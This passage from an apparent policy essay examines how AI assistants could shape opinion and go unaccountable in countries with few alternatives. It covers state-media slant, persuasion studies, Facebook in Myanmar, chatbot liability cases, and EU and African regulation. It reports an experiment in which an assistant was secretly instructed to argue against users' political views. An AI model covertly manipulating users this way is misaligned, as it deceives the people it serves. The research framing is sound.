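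Waight and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2026 that a model became more favourable to the Chinese government after additional training on Chinese state-coordinated media. One of the team, Solomon Messing, repeated the main tests on newer models and published the results on his personal site, solomonmg. He compared answers in the local language with answers in English for 38 countries, each home to most speakers of a language. The less free a country's press, the more the local-language answers favoured its government, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers. Newer models were also better at completing distinctive phrases from Chinese state media, which suggests that they had memorised more of them.

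The correlation across countries and the training experiment together are fairly strong evidence that the language of a question affects how favorably an assistant portrays a government. The correlation alone cannot prove that state media is the cause, since people in repressive countries also censor themselves online. Opening the gateway to more assistants would not fully remove this effect of language, because they learn from much the same text.

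State media can also influence answers through web search. Li and colleagues gave state media articles to four models from 2024 and asked them which country 251 disputed territories belonged to. When the articles came only from the country associated with the language of the question, the answers moved towards that country's claim. This shift was largest when that country's articles were in English. When the models received articles from all the claimants, their answers were more consistent across languages but agreed less often with Wikipedia. A web search in a language with one dominant publisher would resemble the single-country case.

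### Writing with an assistant's suggestions

Evidence that an assistant has a slant does not show that its users adopt it. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, looked for this effect in people's writing. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for leave. Some wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept one by pressing a key.

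The suggestions tended to reflect Western culture, offering pizza and sushi as favourite foods and Christmas as the favourite festival. The Indian participants still relied on them more than the Americans did, with GPT-4o supplying an average of 53% of the characters in the Indians' texts and 42% in the Americans'. The Indians also had to edit suggestions in more of their tasks, and each suggestion they accepted saved them less time.

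With AI suggestions, the Indian participants' writing became more like the Americans', in style as well as in choice of dishes. Some described their own food and festivals as if to a foreigner.

Only 36 Indian participants in the experiment used the suggestions, and it took place in a single session. It measured what people wrote, so a participant who accepted "pizza" may still have preferred biryani. The participants were fluent in English, and most had degrees. GPT-4o adapted when someone had already mentioned something Indian, so its defaults mattered most for people who had written little. Many people who use an assistant to draft a letter in a second language are in that position, and their readers see the effect of those defaults even if the writers' opinions have not changed.

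### How persuasive an assistant can be

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, have a text conversation with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rate it again. Compared with a conversation about a neutral subject, the AI raised agreement by about 13 points, randomly chosen people by 4.7, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours.

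Much of the AI's advantage came from the amount of information it provided. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. In another test, the AI raised about three times as much money for a charity as professional canvassers did.

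These participants had agreed to discuss a subject the researchers chose. People who use an assistant for recipes and homework may seldom discuss politics with it. To test this, Velez and colleagues built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks.

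In one group, the system prompt told the assistant to argue quietly against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the assistant without that instruction. At the end, each person in one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

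Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a monthly payment of US$1,500, the effect was 1 percentage point for the covert argument and 21 points for the open conversation. The 1-point effect is too small to distinguish from zero (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), though the covert argument did have a small effect on the broader measure of opinion.

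The covert arguments were rare and short. Only 60% of the group received a message mentioning basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The assistant raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations and used a median of 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who received more of these messages were no more persuaded than people who received fewer.

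The comparison probably exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade. The covert argument's estimated effect was 0.099, about three times the overall figure, among people who had an opening for it within a day of the final survey. In a separate test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that favoured it. This moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later.

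Users also partly noticed the covert persuasion. They rated the assistant as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that manipulates its users risks losing them. That risk is much weaker protection for someone with a WhatsApp bundle in Zimbabwe, who can stop using Meta AI but has no other major assistant to switch to.

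### Years of reliance on one assistant

None of these experiments tested years of reliance on one assistant by people with few other sources. The longest lasted 12 weeks and involved Americans who could search the web, watch the news and use other assistants. None included Meta's current assistant, Meta AI, which people on WhatsApp bundles are most likely to depend on.

The short experiments don't show how far opinion would move over a longer period. If 1 point every eight weeks accumulated, opinion would move by about 6.5 points in a year, but Velez and colleagues asked one of their questions every week and saw no clear sign that the effect was growing. Longer exposure might add nothing, or it might matter more once people stopped hearing opposing views. Relatives, churches and radio stations would still influence people, even where only one assistant was available.

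Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, which leaves little room for covert persuasion on those subjects. This limit may matter less for other subjects. When a user asks about contraception, debt or how to discipline a child, nobody has to steer the conversation there. The assistant's values then shape the whole answer, as an open argument would, even if nobody at the company intended to persuade anyone. This is an inference, since the experiments studied deliberate persuasion on subjects that researchers had chosen.

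Omissions are even harder to study this way, because persuasion experiments measure how people respond to arguments they have received. Someone who asks about a protest and gets a refusal or an official slogan may never learn what happened if the assistant is their only source. Their opinions may stay the same, so a survey of attitudes might record no change.

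## Who can be held to account for the answers

When an assistant gives dangerous advice or leaves out what happened at a protest, the harm continues until someone makes the provider fix it. In Myanmar, most people came to get their information through Facebook before anyone there could force the company to act.

### Facebook in Myanmar

Only 1.1% of people in Myanmar used the internet in 2012. Around 2013 the price of SIM cards fell sharply and mobile operators started offering free data for Facebook, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook still can't shake hate speech in Myanmar*. Most phones sold there came with the app preinstalled, the New Statesman reported. By 2018 Facebook had 18 million users in the country, about a third of the population, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018).

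Facebook was slow to hire people who could read Burmese. In 2014 it had one Burmese-speaking reviewer, a contractor in Dublin. In 2015 it had about four for 7.3 million users. Reviewers in Manila who couldn't read Burmese also handled posts from Myanmar, and one recalled telling the company that they couldn't read the language. Reuters found that by June 2018 a contractor in Kuala Lumpur had about 60 people reviewing posts from Myanmar, but Facebook still had no employee in the country. Software was little help, because most people typed Burmese in Zawgyi, a font that encodes the letters differently from the international standard.

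In 2017 Myanmar's army attacked the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and about 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that for most users there "Facebook is the Internet", that people had used it to spread hate, and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively.

The mission itself used the complaints system four times to report a post that called a human rights worker a traitor, under which other users called for his death. Each time, Facebook replied that the post did not break its rules. Facebook removed the post weeks later, after a contact at the company intervened, and the mission still found at least 16 copies several months after that (The Intercept's *Facebook Brushed Off the U.N. Five Separate Times Over Calls for Murder* (2018)).

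It is uncertain how much of the violence Facebook caused. The army was the main perpetrator, and the state had persecuted the Rohingya for decades before Facebook arrived. The mission called for an independent study of how far posts had led to violence. It also regretted that Facebook could not give it figures for Myanmar, which outsiders needed to judge the company's response.

In November 2018 Facebook published an assessment it had commissioned from the non-profit BSR, and agreed with its conclusion that the company had not done enough. By then Facebook had 99 Burmese-speaking reviewers. According to Warofka (2018), in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Facebook's systems found 63% of the hate speech the company acted on in Myanmar before anyone reported it, up from 13% in late 2017.

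A recent test suggests that complaining still achieves little. Between August 2025 and July 2026, Human Rights Myanmar, an advocacy group, followed 232 Facebook posts that it considered hateful enough to justify restriction under international law. More than half disappeared within a month. The group reported the 100 that remained, and Facebook accepted three of the reports. Appeals succeeded 15% of the time, and over a third of the original posts stayed online. Many rejections came exactly 96 or 120 hours after the report, so software may have closed some complaints unread. The group had searched for hateful posts, so its sample can't show how common they are, but it is a reasonable test of the complaints system.

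### What became of the lawsuits

Rohingya refugees sued Meta in California for at least US$150 billion, arguing that Facebook's software had promoted hateful posts because they kept people on the site. A district court dismissed the case because the refugees had sued too late. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected their appeal for a different reason in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026). Under Section 230, an American law from 1996, nobody can sue an online company as the publisher of something another person wrote. The judges held that recommending posts counts as publishing, but all three added that their court's earlier decisions, which bound them, had stretched the law too far.

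The refugees asked the court to apply Myanmar's law instead. But their own expert could not find a single Myanmar case about a social media company, and the judges decided that the country's interest in protecting its people had too little basis in its written law. The argument would have been stronger for a country with a clear statute on platform liability, although one of the judges thought Section 230 would override foreign law anyway.

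The refugees also alleged that people could post in Burmese but could report posts only through an English interface, and this part of the case might have survived. In 2025 the same court had allowed a claim about faulty reporting tools to proceed against Twitter. But the refugees' lawyers barely mentioned the reporting interface on appeal, so the judges did not consider it. Two of the refugees asked for a rehearing by the full court, which Meta opposed, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. The court does not seem to have ruled on the request.

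Governments also had trouble getting information from Facebook. The Gambia, which had brought a genocide case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice, asked an American court in 2020 to make Facebook hand over material from accounts it had removed. A magistrate judge ordered the company to do so in 2021, but a more senior judge set the order aside that December, mainly because an American privacy law protects users' stored messages. Facebook had started giving data to a UN investigation in August 2020, two years after preserving it.

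### Applying the same tests to an assistant

Holding a provider to account depends on whether someone can see the error, whether the people harmed can complain in their own language, whether an authority can demand data, and whether a penalty is large enough to change the company's behaviour. An assistant differs from Facebook in each of these respects, though most of what follows is an inference from how assistants work.

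In Myanmar, outsiders could at least see the errors. Human Rights Myanmar found posts by searching for keywords, and the UN mission could quote the comments under the post it reported. But conversations with Meta AI are private. Researchers can ask it questions, but they may not get the answers other users got. They could also invite people to donate their conversations, as 3,500 WhatsApp users in Uttar Pradesh did with their group messages. Volunteers are not typical users, but a few hundred donated chats in Shona would show what people ask and how the assistant words its replies.

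Complaining is also harder with an assistant because the user has to know the answer was wrong. The Rohingya recognised the threats they saw, but a parent who gave a child the wrong dose on an assistant's advice may never connect the dose with what followed. People who do notice an error can usually mark the answer as bad, but this does not entitle them to a reply or a correction.

Reading complaints in many languages has become much cheaper since 2018, because a model can translate them. But if the assistant misunderstood a question in Shona, the same company's model may also misunderstand the complaint about it, so people who speak the language would still have to check a sample. Reviewers can get even one short text wrong. In 2021 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, restored a Burmese post that Facebook had removed as hate speech against Chinese people,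 partly because the word in question can also mean the Chinese state. The Board also asked Facebook to give moderators their internal rules in the language they review. The Board reviews decisions about posts, so someone who gets a wrong answer from Meta AI presumably can't appeal to it.

An authority investigating an AI assistant would probably find more data than the UN mission could have, because the provider can keep the questions, the answers, the model version and the system prompt in force at the time. A regulator could ask how many people in Zimbabwe asked about children's fevers last month and what the assistant told them. No company has to publish such figures there, just as Facebook never had to for Myanmar. The conversations are also far more revealing than public posts, because people ask assistants about pregnancies, debts and politicians, so the power to demand them is dangerous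 if an authority abuses it.

### What courts have decided about false answers

The Section 230 immunity that protected Meta in the Rohingya case probably does not cover an AI assistant's answers, because the assistant composes them itself. Without that immunity, a provider is easier to sue, but the person harmed still has to prove fault and damage.

The American radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI and lost after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he was accused of embezzling money from a gun rights group. In May 2025 a Georgia court held that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about mistakes, and that Walters had not shown negligence. The journalist had not believed or published the claim, so it did no damage. Under the same reasoning, a standard warning could protect the provider even when someone does believe an answer.

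In August 2025 Meta settled a similar case brought by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, whom Meta AI had falsely linked to the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias in its AI. A well-known American with good lawyers therefore gained some influence over an assistant that people on WhatsApp bundles in Zimbabwe also use but have no comparable way to influence.

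German judges have been stricter. In September 2025 the Hamburg regional court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after Grok falsely wrote on X that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court treated the statement as xAI's own. But the post was public, so Campact could show the judges exactly what Grok had written.

An AI assistant gave a user in China wrong details about a university campus and, when he objected, promised him 100,000 yuan if the answer turned out to be wrong. He sued, and the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected his claim in a decision that Chinese media reported in January 2026. The court held that an assistant cannot make a binding promise for its provider, and that a provider is liable for an ordinary mistake only if it was at fault. This provider had warned users about errors and taken steps to reduce them.

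In these cases, claimants did best when a false statement was public and named them. Someone who acts on a wrong medicine dose given in a private chat has a weaker claim, because the answer was not public and did not name them. They would also have to show that the answer caused the injury. No court seems to have ruled on such a case yet.

From 9 December 2026, the EU's new rules on defective products will cover software, including AI systems. This may help injured people, who will not have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. It is unclear whether a bad answer makes the software defective. An Austrian newspaper once advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. In 2021 the EU's top court held that wrong advice does not make a newspaper a defective product.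 Providers will probably argue that an assistant's answer is the same kind of information. Claimants can reply that the software produces the advice, whereas a newspaper only carries it.

A local company may be easier to sue than the AI provider. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website misinformed him about refunds, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. A Zimbabwean court could probably reach Econet, which has offices and money in the country, more easily than Google, whose assistant Econet promotes. But Econet could argue that it only supplied the connection.

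### Powers in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which underlie most assistants. It can demand documents, test a model through the provider's interface or by examining its source code, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. Providers must describe how they trained their models, and those with the most powerful models must also check them for serious risks and report serious incidents. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

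The EU's AI Act does not require a model's answers about medicine or elections to be correct. It defines the most serious risks by their effect on the EU, so an assistant that was reliable in German but dangerous in Shona could comply. If a provider corrects the model itself, users outside Europe benefit too. But a provider can also limit a change to Europe, as Meta did when it readmitted rival assistants to WhatsApp.

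The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, deals more directly with what users encounter. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot designated under the Act. ChatGPT had 159 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March, and the threshold is 45 million (The Next Web, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, 2026). Lawyers had disagreed about whether a service that writes its own answers counts as a search engine. The Commission decided that ChatGPT does, because it answers questions partly by searching the web (EMARKETER, *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*).

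OpenAI must comply with the EU's Digital Services Act by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). It will have to assess the risks that ChatGPT poses to public health, elections and fundamental rights, reduce them, and pay for an independent audit every year. Approved researchers can also request data. This comes closest to letting outsiders see private answers, but it is not yet clear how much of ChatGPT's data researchers can get. The Act's detailed rules on complaints and appeals apply to platforms that host users' posts, so they probably do not help someone who received a wrong answer.

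### What an African state can enforce

For most Africans, the main rules governing an assistant are the provider's terms. WhatsApp's terms for users outside Europe send most disputes to courts in California and limit the company's liability to US$100 or the amount the user paid in the past year, whichever is greater. Meta AI is free, so a Zimbabwean who relied on a wrong answer from it in WhatsApp could recover at most US$100 under those terms. A local court might refuse to apply them, but only if someone brought a case.

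Nigeria and Kenya do not seem to have a general AI law in force, though politicians in both have proposed one. Their strongest existing tools are data protection laws, which require companies to handle personal data fairly and to correct false statements about a person. These laws could apply if an assistant falsely accused a Nigerian teacher of a crime, but not if it recommended the wrong fertiliser dose, because that is not personal data. The table compares the largest fines for a company with Meta's revenue of about US$200 billion a year.

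| Law | Largest fine | For a company with Meta's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About US$6 billion |
| EU Digital Services Act | 6% of worldwide turnover | About US$12 billion |
| Nigeria's Data Protection Act 2023 | 2% of annual revenue or 10 million naira, whichever is higher | About US$4 billion, if worldwide revenue counts |
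| Kenya's Data Protection Act 2019 | 1% of annual turnover or 5 million shillings, whichever is lower | About US$39,000 |

Kenya's data protection law caps a company's fine at 5 million shillings (about US$39,000) or 1% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. Meta takes in US$39,000 about every six seconds, so the fine is negligible for the companies that could dominate a country's information. Changing "lower" to "higher" would cost Kenya nothing, but collecting a large fine from a company with few assets there would be harder.

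Kenya's courts may be more useful than its regulator. In April 2025 the High Court in Nairobi rejected Meta's argument that Kenyan courts had no power over it, and ruled that it could hear a case against the company over posts that spread hatred during the war in northern Ethiopia. One claimant is the son of an Ethiopian professor whom gunmen killed after Facebook posts identified and threatened him. The claimants want a compensation fund of about US$2.4 billion and more moderators for African languages. The court does not seem to have decided the case yet, but it has agreed to hear it, whereas the similar Rohingya claim failed in California before any court considered the evidence.

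Nigeria has gone furthest in making Meta pay. Its competition and consumer authority fined the company US$220 million in 2024, largely over WhatsApp's use of Nigerians' data, and a tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. Fines from two other agencies brought the total to about US$290 million. Meta told a court that it might have to close Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria, but it kept both running and settled its dispute with the data protection commission in October 2025.

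The African Union cannot fine a company, so its member states would have to enforce any common rules themselves. The continental AI strategy it adopted in 2024 is advice to governments, and its convention on cybersecurity and data protection, which came into force in 2023, binds only the states that have ratified it.

### Whether one provider is easier to inspect

Hedden and Raghavan argue that a single hiring algorithm may be easier to correct than many, and a similar argument applies to a dominant AI assistant. A health ministry cannot monitor every healer, radio host and family group in a country, but it can test one assistant and call one company about its errors. If it asked 200 common health questions 20 times each in English, Shona and Ndebele, it would get 12,000 answers. Checking them all would cost about US$110,000 at the US$9.17 per assessment that the Rwandan researchers paid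 their raters. At a tenth of that price, it would cost about US$11,000, little enough to repeat every few months.

Myanmar offers some evidence for this. On the day the UN mission accused the army of genocide, Facebook removed the accounts of 20 military-linked people and organisations, including the commander-in-chief, within minutes, according to Frontier Myanmar's *Has Facebook censored Myanmar’s commander-in-chief?*. It also kept the data for investigators, which Irving (2018) welcomed in *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’*. Nobody could have cut off the same messages so quickly if the army had spread them through hundreds of radio stations and leaflets.

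But Facebook was already a single provider during the years when it failed to act, so having only one company to contact did not ensure that it would act. A company with central control can also reverse a correction as quickly as it made it. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would remove fewer posts automatically, and its global removals of hateful and violent posts then fell sharply. Human Rights Myanmar could not establish that this change caused the results of its own test. Still, a decision Meta made in the United States, during an American argument about free speech, applied to Myanmar, where hate speech had preceded mass killing.

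The argument for one provider therefore depends on someone being able to inspect that provider and make it respond. The EU can do both, at least in theory. Where nobody can, having several providers gives users some protection even without a regulator, because they can compare answers or switch.

### When the provider can leave

A small country has less bargaining power. Suppose an assistant has two million users there and earns the provider US$1 a year from each. Requiring the provider to employ 20 reviewers who speak the local language, at US$15,000 each, would cost US$300,000 and leave it a reason to stay. A fine of US$5 million would exceed two years' income, and the provider might prefer to leave. Modest, specific demands, such as a test in the local language before launch, are therefore more likely to work than large fines. Several countries making the same demand together would also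 be harder to abandon than one.

Meta did not carry out its threat to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Nigeria, but that country has more than 200 million people and both services earn money from advertising. An AI assistant is much easier to remove, because the provider can switch it off in one country and keep the messaging app that people use every day. Meta did this with some of its AI tools in Brazil in July 2024, when the data protection authority objected to its use of people's posts for training. It restored them after the authority accepted a plan to comply. Zimbabwe might wait longer, because Brazil is one of WhatsApp's largest markets.

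People on WhatsApp bundles would lose the most. A regulator that gets tough on their behalf therefore risks harming them, unless it first makes sure a second assistant is available.

### When the state needs checking

This assumes that the authority wants accurate answers. In Myanmar the government and army had encouraged hatred of the Rohingya, and the UN mission used the commander-in-chief's Facebook posts as evidence of intent to commit genocide. If those authorities had been able to demand data from Facebook or dictate corrections in 2017, they would probably have used that power against people reporting the killings.

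A foreign provider that refuses such demands may not protect its users for long. After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the Norwegian mobile operator Telenor came under pressure to switch on equipment for intercepting calls and messages. It sold its business there in 2022, and a local company with links to the army became the majority owner. The sale kept Telenor from taking part in the surveillance but left its customers with an operator less likely to resist it.

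Zimbabwe's situation is much less extreme, but it raises the same difficulty. The telecoms regulator is also the data protection authority, so one state body would both license the networks and inspect what people ask. In 2025 the journalist Blessed Mhlanga spent more than two months in jail on charges under the country's cyber and data protection law, after broadcasting interviews with a critic of the president. An official who can order Meta to correct a wrong malaria dose could use the same power to make it change an answer about that critic.

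Dividing the powers would reduce the danger. Testers can check whether an assistant gives the right drug dose by asking it themselves, without reading anyone's conversations, and can publish the results. A university, a medical association or a group of neighbouring countries could do this without the local government's help, and could test answers about elections and protests the same way. A law could also require the provider to publish every correction a government requests, so that people outside the country could see which answers officials wanted to change. In countries with independent courts, access to users' conversations could require an order from one of those courts.
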